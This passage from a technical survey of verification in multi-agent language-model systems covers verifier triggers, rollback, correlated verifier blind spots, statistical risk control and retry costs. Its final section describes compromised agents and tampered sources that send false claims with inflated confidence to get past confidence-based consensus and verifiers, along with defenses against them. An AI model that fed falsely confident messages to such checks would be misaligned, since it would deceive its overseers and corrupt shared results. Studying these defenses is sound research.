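The test is therefore a better choice than the sturdier check until the operator is about 42% sure that the test is degraded, even though the sturdier check always catches more errors. If only 5% of inputs are corrupted, the sturdier check never catches enough extra errors to justify using it. The operator should then run the test until the chance of a fault reaches about 77%, and stop checking altogether after that. Anand and Singh prove that the best policy always starts with the test and then switches to one fixed alternative, provided that the fault doesn't also make agents produce more errors.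 When they dropped that condition, the best policy had a different form in 9 of 500 random settings.

By the same arithmetic, a better check gains more where more of the inputs are already corrupted. In an unchecked chain with 5% new errors per agent, 5% of the second agent's inputs are corrupted and 14.3% of the fourth agent's. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% gains 0.57 at the second agent and 1.63 at the fourth, so if the upgrade needs a gain above 1 to be worthwhile, it is justified only at the fourth. As before, the one-step formula leaves out the benefit to later agents.

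In simulations with the same total spending, switching between checks lowered expected cost by at most 0.045 compared with the best fixed mix. Switching didn't help when the mismatches carried no information, or when one check was best whether or not the test was degraded. Anand and Singh's only trial with a real model had four tasks and eight claims, and every result was correct, so it can't show whether the policy works.

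### Running ahead while a check is pending

A slow verifier delays every agent that waits for it. *Sherlock* avoids most of this delay with *speculative execution*. When a node finishes, the system passes the unchecked output to the next agents while the node's verifier runs in the background. If the verifier confirms the output, the system keeps those agents' work. If the verifier changes it, the system performs a *rollback*, discarding everything that depended on the old output and rerunning those steps with the new one.

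This pays because verifiers often leave an output as it was. The *match rate*, the share of outputs that stay the same after a check, was commonly above 0.6 for instruction, coding and mathematics tasks. For tool use, some verifiers had match rates of only 0.10 to 0.13. The expected waste is

(1 − match rate) × cost of the steps run ahead

including the cost of any checks on those steps. The system runs ahead only through steps that can finish before the pending check does, and the operator can also set a maximum for the expected waste.

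In the bus report, suppose the check on the research agent's count takes 10 seconds. The analysis agent takes 4 seconds and the report agent 5, and together they cost 10 cents. If the system waits for the check before running them, the report takes 10 + 9 = 19 seconds. If it runs them during the check, the report takes 10 seconds when the count stands and 19 when it changes. At a match rate of 0.7, running ahead takes 12.7 seconds on average, which saves 6.3 seconds for an expected waste of 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents. At a match rate of 0.1, it saves only 0.9 seconds on average, for an expected waste of 9 cents.

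The match rate doesn't measure whether the verifier was right. If the verifier misses an error, the system keeps work built on a false claim, and the formula counts this as a success. A harmful flip makes the system throw away correct work and rerun the later steps on a wrong figure, which the formula counts as wasted computation.

Rolling back after every change in wording would waste most of the benefit, so *Sherlock* keeps the later work if the old and new outputs are similar enough. It measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. This score separated equivalent answers from different ones fairly well on instruction and tool tasks, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.88. It was barely better than chance on code, at 0.56, and worse than chance on mathematics, at 0.35, where different answers tended to have more similar wording than equivalent ones.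 The system therefore always rolls back on code and mathematics.

This rule could miss the error in the bus count. "The fleet has 4,200 electric buses" and "The fleet has 2,400 electric buses" share five of six words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.83. If the system treats this as an ordinary language task and the threshold is below 0.83, the 70% stays in the report even though the verifier found the right number. Comparing the numbers separately would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

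### How much time and accuracy Sherlock gained

Ro and colleagues report that *Sherlock* raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same workflows without verification. It was also more accurate on all three benchmarks than AFlow, a method that searches for good workflow designs by trying many of them, and its verification cost 26.0% less. A simpler system that picked a verifier from a table of task categories was less accurate than *Sherlock* and cost more.

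The next table gives the time saved by running ahead, compared with waiting for each check. The 99th percentile describes the slowest runs.

| Benchmark | Average time to finish all steps | Average time to a verified answer | Verified answer, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTCollection) | −51.4% | −21.9% | −52.0% |
| Mathematics (OMEGA) | −53.4% | −30.6% | −5.5% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −62.9% | −48.7% | −52.6% |

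The paper's headline saving of up to 48.7% is the largest of the three average savings for a verified answer. The first column lists larger savings, but for answers that may still change, so they help only users who can act on a provisional result.

The models are now old, and most were small. Llama-3.1-8B was the worker, Qwen2.5-7B gave second opinions, an 8-billion-parameter model was the judge, and Llama-3.3-70B was the larger critic. A stronger worker would leave fewer errors to fix, which would probably shrink the accuracy gain but raise the match rate, so running ahead of the checks would waste less computation.

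### Why a strong correction can overshoot when it is late

Rollback returns the system to the point that the verifier judged. Many multi-agent discussions don't roll back. The agents keep talking, and the correction arrives as another message about a claim they may already have changed. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models what can go wrong.

Each agent's belief is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth. Some agents, the correctors, have verified evidence and always hold the true value. In each round, every other agent's error changes like this:

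new error = current error − pull towards neighbors − β × (error δ rounds ago) + pull from faulty agents

The number β is the dose, the share of the old error that verification tries to remove in one round, and δ is the delay. The loop is stable if the beliefs settle down. Itkin proves that they do only while the dose stays below a ceiling, which generally falls as the delay grows. When agents move towards their neighbors very slowly, the ceiling is

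2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

which is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.28 for five. A verifier that takes five rounds to respond must therefore correct much more gently than one that takes a single round.

For example, suppose one agent believes that the city has 2,500 electric buses when the true figure is 2,400. The example leaves out the agent's neighbors and any faulty agents, and corrections are based on the agent's belief from two rounds earlier.

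| Round | Belief with a dose of 0.3 | Belief with a dose of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 2,470 | 2,410 |
| 2 | 2,440 | 2,320 |
| 3 | 2,410 | 2,230 |
| 4 | 2,389 | 2,221 |
| 6 | 2,374 | 2,446 |
| 8 | 2,384 | 2,703 |

With the larger dose, the agent's estimate is almost right after one round. But the next two corrections still respond to the old figure of 2,500, so they push the estimate well below the truth. Later corrections respond to that low figure and push the estimate too high, and the swings grow. With the smaller dose, the estimate also overshoots, but it settles.

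If faulty agents keep pulling beliefs away from the truth, the beliefs settle at a wrong value. Weaker correction increases this error, and for a single agent, halving the correction strength doubles it. The delay does not affect this error as long as the loop is stable.

Itkin also asks which agents should be correctors. The proposed method adds correctors one at a time, choosing the agent that most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances spread through the network. It achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In a network of three linked groups of five agents, eight correctors chosen this way reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. This result is about the measure, not language models. Itkin also gives an example in which the placement that scores better on the measure leaves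 a larger average squared error.

#### Tests on real models

The evidence from real language models is much weaker than the mathematics. In one experiment, three agents estimated answers to eight numerical questions. A program that had the true values calculated a correction from either an old or a current estimate, and the prompt included an instruction to follow it. At a dose of 0.5, the mathematical model predicts stable behavior with no delay and instability with a delay of five rounds.

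For five of the six models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Phi-4, estimates varied more with the delay than without it on all eight questions. The result for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, was inconclusive. With the delay, between 58% and 100% of each model's runs clearly overshot the true value in both directions, compared with at most 4% without it. But the program imposed the correction rule, so the experiment mainly shows that agents can follow a delayed instruction. It doesn't show that a model acting as verifier produces such corrections.

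A larger study came closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents running qwen3.8 answered 400 factual questions over 48 states while four fixed peers gave wrong answers, and another copy of the model checked their answers against a reference. Itkin compared no delay with a delay of five rounds. Agents declined to answer too often to tell from the data whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less. On both question sets, the share of correct answers was about one percentage point higher with the delay, which could be due to chance.

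The September 2026 revision of the paper also reports that earlier runs had mislabeled the delay by one round, and withdraws a claim that a diagnostic had recovered the model's coefficients from those runs. Oscillation from late checks is therefore an unproven possibility to test for in a long discussion. A system that rolls back avoids this particular mechanism because it applies each correction to the claim the verifier checked.

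### Checks on partial reasoning

A single model can also keep reasoning before a verifier has checked its earlier steps. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's reasoning before the model reaches an answer. After every few paragraphs, the system runs the model separately on a copy of the prompt and the text so far, and asks it to write its current result in a fixed format. In a maze task, the result is the list of moves made so far and the number of turns. A program checks this result while the original run continues.

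If the check passes, the original's text is the same as it would have been without a verifier. If it fails, the system deletes everything written since the copy was made, adds the verifier's feedback and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution rather than one the verifier rejected.

These are the accuracies with Qwen3-30B. In the third column, the same model judges four complete answers and picks one. In the fourth, a question counts as solved if any of the four answers is right, which a real system could achieve only by choosing perfectly. Four answers take about four times as many tokens as one. The tokens for *interwhen* are in parentheses in the last column.

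| Task | One answer | Best of four, chosen by the model | Best of four, chosen perfectly | interwhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.5% | 88.6% | 91.2% | 98.6% (1.33×) |
| Positions on a map | 74.7% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% (1.53×) |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 95.0% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 97.2% (0.62×) |
| Hardest logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 79.2% | 70.3% | 97.4% | 89.6% (1.03×) |
| Verifiable code (VERINA) | 56.1% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 71.6% (1.34×) |

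Checking partial work helped most on mazes and maps, where it beat even always picking the best of four answers. Bhat and colleagues suggest this is because the intermediate checks test something the final check doesn't. The final answer in a maze task may be just the number of right turns, which gives a verifier little to examine, but during the solution it can check whether each move goes through a wall. On the other tasks, the verifier checks the same property halfway and at the end, and making several complete attempts worked better, though it took much more computation.

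The number puzzles used fewer tokens than a single unchecked answer because the program can recognize a complete solution and stop the model there.

The maze result depends on the model, though. With QwQ-32B, *interwhen* raised accuracy only from 85.8% to 87.8%, below the 91.5% from always choosing the better of two answers. Prompting Qwen3-30B to write its steps in a fixed format, without any checks, raised accuracy to 95.5% on mazes and 83.3% on maps, about two-thirds of the gain from *interwhen*. Adding the checks to that prompt raised accuracy by another 3 points on each.

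### Checking before an action that changes data

Rollback works only if the system can undo what it did. In a talk about *interwhen*, Amit Sharma, one of its developers, distinguishes reversible tool calls, which can continue while a check runs, from actions such as sending an email or writing to a company's database. The analysis agent can safely divide 4,200 by 6,000 before the check on 4,200 finishes. But if the report agent has already emailed its sentence to the council, a rollback can't unsend it.

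This suggests a trigger based on consequence instead of uncertainty, which calls the verifier before any action that changes something, however confident the agent is. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, built a system of this kind called BlackSwan. Actions that only read data run immediately. When the agent proposes one that would change data, the system holds it back and goes through three steps:

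1. The model states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before looking for any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or by reading more data.

If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent has to draft a new action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The amount and guest list appear correct, but one guest canceled by message. An agent that only looks for supporting evidence may never read that message, but one that asks how the guest list could be wrong might.

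Oh and colleagues compared BlackSwan with three other methods on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests in nine simulated apps. ReAct and ACE run every action without a check, but ACE also gives the agent a guide drawn from earlier tasks. ACCORD checks the same kind of action as BlackSwan, but looks for evidence that the conditions for the action hold. All results are for Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode on.

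| System | Standard tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 58.4% |
| ACE | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description. Its original paper reports somewhat better results, 81.5% and 69.8%, but BlackSwan still leads by a wide margin. Since both systems check before changes to data, the difference comes from the check, not the trigger. In a separate test without the reasoning mode, listing suspicions in advance gave 81.6% on the harder tasks, against 72.7% when the model formed them as it went along. When the model asked what had to be true for the action to be right, the corresponding figures were 76.0% and 72.6%.

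A poor check at the right moment can still do harm. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, ACCORD completed 14.9% of the standard tasks, compared with 23.2% for ReAct and 41.7% for BlackSwan.

On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many of the harder tasks as ReAct, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. ReAct completes more than half of the harder tasks without checks, so some of the actions BlackSwan rejected were probably sound. Rejecting a sound action means drafting a new one, but it doesn't damage any data.

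None of these studies compares consequence and uncertainty triggers on the same tasks, but the two have different weaknesses. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would miss the typical first mistake in Lin and colleagues' household tasks, while a consequence trigger would check any mistake that changed something. In the bus report, the digits are swapped when an agent reads a table. Reading changes nothing, so a consequence trigger would fire only when the report agent was about to send its sentence. The verifier would then have to trace the 70% figure back through two messages to the table.

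A workflow can also use consequence and uncertainty together, because the first sets the loss in the cost rule and the second sets the chance of error. With the verifier from the earlier example, an action whose failure would lose 400 times the cost of a check is worth checking once the chance of error reaches 0.6%. For an internal note whose failure would lose only four times the cost of a check, the threshold is 48%. In practice, this means checking almost every hard-to-undo action and using confidence to choose among the rest.

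A check triggered by an action can hardly detect an action the agent never takes. Omissions, in which the agent fails to make a required change, were the most common error for every system in the AppWorld tests. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 harder tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. One reason is that BlackSwan also checks the action that ends the task, which is the last chance to notice an omission. It rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, so this final check still missed most failures.

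## Which errors escape both the trigger and the verifier?

A verifier misses an error if it makes the same mistake as the agents. Suppose the transport table has a column of 4,200 "low-emission" buses, of which 2,400 are electric and 1,800 are hybrids, and the research agent takes them all to be electric. A second research agent with similar training probably makes the same mistake. Both report 4,200 electric buses with a confidence of 0.95, so neither a trigger that fires below 0.80 nor one that looks for disagreement calls the verifier. Even if a random check of confident messages calls it, a verifier that also takes all the buses to be electric will find 4,200 in the table and approve the message.

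*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two routes to this kind of false consensus. Agents that share a base model, training history or prompt can make the same error from the start. Agents that begin with different answers can also move towards what looks like the majority view, even if it is wrong. In the second case, the agents disagree at first, so a trigger that compares their first answers could still fire, but one that compares their answers after a discussion could not.

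### Why multiplying the miss rates understates the risk

In the invented system of 200 messages, the trigger does not fire on 4 of the 20 wrong ones (20%). Suppose the verifier misses 2 of the 16 errors it checks (12.5%). An operator who treats the trigger and the verifier as independent filters would multiply the two rates and expect 2.5% of errors, or half an error in 20, to get past both.

But the verifier never sees the untriggered errors. All four get through, along with the two misses, so 30% of the errors survive.

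The product is also a poor guide to what would happen if the operator checked every message. The verifier's 12.5% miss rate comes from errors that made an agent doubtful, so it may not hold for the four untriggered errors, which did not. At that rate, the verifier would be expected to catch 3.5 of the four. If they are shared misreadings, it might catch only one. Three errors would then get past both the trigger and the verifier, six times as many as the product predicts.

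### The ceiling on repeated checks

Adding more checks has the same problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes systems that return an answer only if it passes k checks in a row. If correct answers always pass, the share of returned answers that are correct is

reliability = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)mₖ), with mₖ = E[αᵏ]

Here p₀ is the share of answers that were correct before any check, and α is the chance that one check passes a particular wrong answer. E is the average over all wrong answers, so mₖ is the share of wrong answers that pass all k checks.

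Suppose 80% of answers are correct and a check passes 30% of the wrong ones. If α is 0.3 for every wrong answer, then m₃ is 0.3³ = 0.027, and three checks give a reliability of 0.8 / 0.8054, or 99.3%. But the 30% could also mean that every check passes the same three in ten wrong answers and catches the rest. Then mₖ stays at 0.3 from the first check onward, and reliability stays at 0.8 / 0.86, or 93.0%.

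A test with only one check per answer can't tell these two cases apart. Real verifiers probably fall between them, with α varying from one wrong answer to the next. Han measures the variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

where ᾱ is the average of α. The middle column below uses the distribution from Han's own example, with ρ at 0.3.

| Checks | Independent checks | Partly correlated checks | Shared blind spot |
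|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 99.94% | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.5% | 93.0% |

With five partly correlated checks, the share of wrong answers is 20 times what an operator would expect if the checks were independent. With ten, it is about 3,000 times the expected share.

Later checks catch a smaller share of errors because the errors that reach them are the ones earlier checks missed. Suppose that out of 100 wrong answers, 50 are easy to spot and pass a check 10% of the time, while 50 are hard to spot and pass half the time. The first check passes 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones, or 30% in total. The second passes about 13 of those 30, or 43%, and the third passes 48% of what is left. The pass rate rises because almost all the remaining errors are hard to spot, even though the verifier is as accurate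 as before on each kind.

False rejections can make extra checks harmful. In another of Han's examples, half of the answers start out correct, and a check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then drops to 62.3% after twenty. By then, the checks have rejected most of the correct answers, and the few remaining wrong ones pass almost every time.

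All of Han's tests use simulated data, and the theory represents everything the checks share with a single number, α. Still, the theory suggests that an operator can estimate ρ by running the verifier twice on each of a set of known errors, provided that the system's own agents made those errors. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In one simulation, five verdicts per error could barely distinguish a verifier that always passes a tenth of the errors (a ceiling of 91%) from one that passes that tenth 97% of the time (a ceiling of 100%). Fifty verdicts per error separated the two.

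### Blind spots in cheap verifiers

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many wrong answers real verifiers accept. A small Qwen2.5 "student" model solved mathematics problems, and an OpenAI model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. If the judge rejected a solution, a stronger model replaced it. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could count the wrong answers the judge accepted.

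| Student | Verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 12% (8–17%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 55% (44–66%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Hard MATH problems | 42% (32–53%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini | Hard MATH problems | 5–9% (2–17%) |

The same verifier missed a larger share of errors from larger student models, up to about 7 billion parameters, after which the rate leveled off. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes. If they are right, upgrading only the agents will leave fewer errors, but the verifier will miss a larger share of them.

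Part of this trend may come from the scoring. Even the largest student got about 23% of the 300 grade-school problems wrong, while the 4-billion-parameter model in SEVRA got only 6.6% wrong on the same test. If the scoring program marked some correct answers as wrong, a verifier that rightly accepted them would appear to have missed errors, and this would inflate the figures most for strong students.

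On hard MATH problems, GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the errors but rejected 46% of solutions, when only 39% were wrong. About four-fifths of its rejections were therefore justified, and even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of solutions. The main expense comes from the student's frequent errors, so Rajput and colleagues attribute too much of the expense to the verifier when they conclude that a strong one cancels the savings from a cheap student.

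Rajput and colleagues trained the 7B student on corrections of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected, which made the student worse. Over the rounds, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate estimated from the verifier's own verdicts stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so another could follow a different path. But the gap is large, and no measure based on the same verifier could have revealed it. A random check of confident messages has the same limitation unless it uses a different source of truth.

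### A model checking its own mistakes

A verifier is most likely to share an agent's blind spots when both are the same model. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model that misses its own errors lacks the knowledge to correct them or fails to apply it. The study placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, and recorded how often the model still reached the correct result. The errors ranged from wrong answers on simple sums to faulty steps in long solutions.

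The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own answer rather than in a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. For example, a model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from 28.4% of the same errors in its own answer. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

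Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer 4.5% of the time on average with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. With the mode off, adding only the word "Wait" after the error raised the rate to 79.3%. Tsui attributes the difference to ordinary instruction data, which contains almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake and fixing it.

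Han cites the 64.5% as the share of their own errors that models miss when checking their work, but Tsui inserted the errors, and the figure is a ratio of two accuracies. It is therefore a poor estimate of how often current reasoning models overlook their own errors.

Tsui also tested errors that the models had actually made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Passing an agent's message to a fresh copy of the same model also presents the model's own error as someone else's, so it should help a little. But at least 89% of the errors in these tests survived, either because the model lacked the knowledge to correct them or because it still failed to use it.

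### Do different model families make the same errors?

Operators often choose a verifier from another company, hoping it will make different errors. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this with three small judges from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B). They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. The judges then decided from memory whether each claim was true.

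The average correlation between the judges' misses was 0.40 for one kind of change and 0.37 for the other, where independent judges would have a correlation near zero. All three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 and 18.1 times as often, respectively, as their individual miss rates would predict if the judges were independent. For example, three independent judges that each miss 30% of false claims would all miss 2.7% of them, and a ratio of 3.1 would raise this to about 8.4%. The ratio of 18.1 doesn't imply a stronger correlation, because the predicted rate is the product of three miss rates. When each judge misses few claims, that product is so small that even a modest overlap is many times larger.

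As Zhou and Lin point out, a trigger based on disagreement would not fire on any of these unanimous errors.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. This figure depends on how many wrong answers are available. With four options per question, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree 33% of the time.

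There is less evidence for 2026 models. Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, close to what Zhou and Lin found for small judges. Han also cites Chen's study of 67 frontier models, which shows that the rate at which all the models fail together limits the accuracy of any method for picking among their answers. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this rate, so an operator has to measure it directly.

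Kohli's result suggests that the problem persists in stronger models. But both papers appeared by June 2026, so they can't show whether it persists in later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

A verifier from a different family can still help, and it helps more the more its blind spot differs from the first verifier's. In the example with a ceiling of 93.0%, if the second verifier catches half of the errors that were invisible to the first, the invisible share falls from 30% to 15% and the ceiling rises to 96.4%. Rajput and colleagues simulated a more favorable case, in which four verifiers had independent blind spots. The final error rate fell from 25% to 14%, but every answer needed four verifier calls. The judges in *JuryProbe* were far from independent, so a real panel would probably gain less.

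### Evidence from outside the models

Zhou and Lin also gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim. Unanimous acceptance of false claims fell to zero, both on the altered claims and on a separate set of scientific claims, which changing the model family had not achieved. The result is a best case, though, because the references were correct and relevant by construction. When the judges instead used references from a keyword search, they accepted fewer false claims than without references, but also fewer true ones.

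*JuryProbe* turns this into a trigger that responds to agreement. The operator tests the panel on labeled false claims. If the panel's errors overlap too much, the system looks up a reference for every claim the majority accepts; otherwise it relies on the panel's votes. On a set of claims chosen to have little error overlap, the rule skipped the lookups, which would have covered about 28% of claims, and the false acceptance rate rose by 0.4 percentage points. The trigger is set once for the whole panel, so it can't identify which claims need a reference.

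Asking a verifier to scrutinize a claim harder without giving it new evidence seems to help much less. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) had a model compare each claim with similar but incompatible alternatives, such as a different date or place, without telling it which was the original. On 182 claims from biographies, the resulting scores had an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance. A score for agreement between models had an AUROC of 0.687 on its own, but 0.652 when combined with these scores. The model probably lacked the facts to choose between the alternatives, as would a verifier that saw only the bus count.

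Demanding instructions can also make a verifier leave a claim undecided. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested pipelines that criticize scientific claims and try to refute them, using five frontier-class models. The pipelines greatly increased false negatives because the models answered "Uncertain" instead of giving a verdict that might be wrong.

For the bus report, the best check would use a source that separates hybrids from electric buses, such as the vehicle register. Rereading the same table can reveal swapped digits, but not a misleading column heading.

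### What statistical risk control can promise

Another remedy is to limit how many errors get through, since some can't be detected. Rahali and colleagues studied answers that one model writes by combining several models' responses. They split each answer into claims, score each claim by how strongly the responses support it, and drop those below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they take a set of answers with labeled claims and find the best-supported false claim in each. For a target of 90%, they set the cutoff high enough that no more than about 10% of those false claims would pass it.

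If new questions resemble the labeled ones, at least 90% of new answers will on average contain no false claim. But the models strongly support widely shared falsehoods, so the cutoff has to be very high, and most true claims fall below it. On biographies, the method kept only 3.1% of true claims at the 90% target. Across six targets, it kept between 1.7% and 9.8%, and left between 30% and 75% of answers empty. Empty answers still satisfy the guarantee because they contain no false claims. The method did better on medical questions, where it kept 37.3% of true claims and 89.8% of answers contained no false ones.

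*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports that a related method, which uses several models and adapts its filtering, can meet its target and still keep many true claims. The loss of true claims therefore varies between versions of this approach.

*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. The system lowers a claim's confidence when the agents disagree about the facts. It then uses labeled data to choose an acceptance threshold that keeps this rate within a set limit. With a limit of 2%, recall (presumably the share of true claims that the system accepts) was 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines.

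The penalty improves the ranking of claims on which agents disagree, but it doesn't lower the score of a false claim that they all support. If two research agents and a checking agent all give 4,200 a confidence of 0.95, the score stays at 0.95. Calibration can count such errors in the labeled data and raise the threshold to compensate, but it can't identify them. A budget of 2% still allows an average of 20 false claims per 1,000 accepted, and these are likely to include many of the shared errors. As with Selective Strong Verification, the guarantee also depends on the verdicts being correct, so the labels have to come from outside the system.

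### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Many systems respond to a rejection by generating a new answer and checking again. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive exact error rates and costs for imperfect verification as part of a broader theory of what agents cost to run. The basic calculation is short. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts an attempt is

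A = pt + (1 − p)α

If attempts are independent and the system retries until the verifier accepts an answer, it needs 1/A attempts on average, and a fraction (1 − p)α / A of accepted answers are wrong. This table assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 7% |
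| 50% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 55% |
| 0% | 3.3 | 100% |

The system therefore uses the most compute on the questions it is least likely to get right. When the model can't answer a question, each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. If one attempt would get a wrong answer accepted 30% of the time, five attempts would get one accepted 83% of the time.

This can cancel the verifier's entire benefit. Suppose the model always answers 80% of the questions correctly and always fails on the other 20%. If the system drops rejected answers, 93.0% of the answers it returns are correct. If it retries until the verifier accepts, it eventually returns an answer to every question, but only 80% of those answers are correct, the same as with no verifier. Retrying this way takes an average of 1.47 attempts per question, each followed by a check. With a limit of three attempts,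 85.9% of the returned answers are correct.

Rajput and colleagues cite earlier work by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, which similarly concludes that resampling cannot overcome the rate at which an imperfect verifier accepts wrong answers. With a reliable check, where α is zero, no wrong answer gets through and retrying takes only time and tokens, although it never ends on a question the model can't answer. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to test policies for how often to check, but a program checked each segment of the work, so their comparison avoided the blind spots of a model acting as verifier.

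An operator whose only verifier is a model should limit attempts and treat repeated rejection as a reason to drop the claim or find new evidence. A bus count that passes on its fourth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on its first.

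## Does the design hold when a message is false on purpose?

Most of the errors so far have been unintentional, and an agent's low confidence could sometimes reveal them. Confidence no longer helps reveal errors when someone else controls the agent, because a compromised agent can attach any confidence to any claim. For example, it could report 4,200 electric buses with a confidence of 0.99.

An honest agent can also send a false message if its source has been tampered with. If someone has altered the transport table to read 4,200, the agent copies that figure correctly and has good reason to be confident in it. A verifier that checks the same table will confirm the figure.

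Suppose the 200 messages in the invented system come from ten agents sending 20 each, and one compromised agent sends only false messages, all with high confidence. The other nine agents make 18 errors, and the trigger misses about 4 of them. It also misses all 20 messages from the compromised agent, so untriggered errors rise from 4 to about 24.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and lists four places where an attack can begin: outside content or services, a user's access, a member agent, and shared infrastructure such as the coordinator, the memory or the checking system. A compromised member agent controls its own messages but not how other agents judge them, whereas a compromised verifier misleads every agent that relies on it.

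Computer scientists call it a *Byzantine* fault when a member of a network behaves arbitrarily. The classical result is that a network can tolerate such faults in fewer than a third of its members. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), this guarantee doesn't carry over to language-model agents because it assumes that behavior is deterministic and verifiable, and that the number of faulty members is fixed and known. Language models vary their outputs, and the number of compromised agents can change while the system runs.

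### Confidence from the sender or from the receiver

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that networks of seven language-model agents could maintain consensus on grade-school mathematics even when up to six of the agents were malicious. Its method favors answers whose senders report high confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with compromised agents that always reported a confidence of 1.0.

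They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores the sender's number. Each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and its neighbors' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring neighbors' answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds of discussion in a fully connected network. Each network had four of these agents, two weaker honest ones and one compromised one, except in the last row, where three agents were compromised and none were weak.

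| Test and strong model | Confidence from the sender | Score from the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Hard MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Everyday reasoning, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Having the receiver score each message prevented the collapse in every row. But in four of the five rows the strong agents still ended slightly below where they started, so they would have done better without any discussion. The weaker agents gained 3 to 13 points. Every agent scores every message it receives, so the protection isn't selective. With seven agents and six rounds, each question takes 91 model calls.

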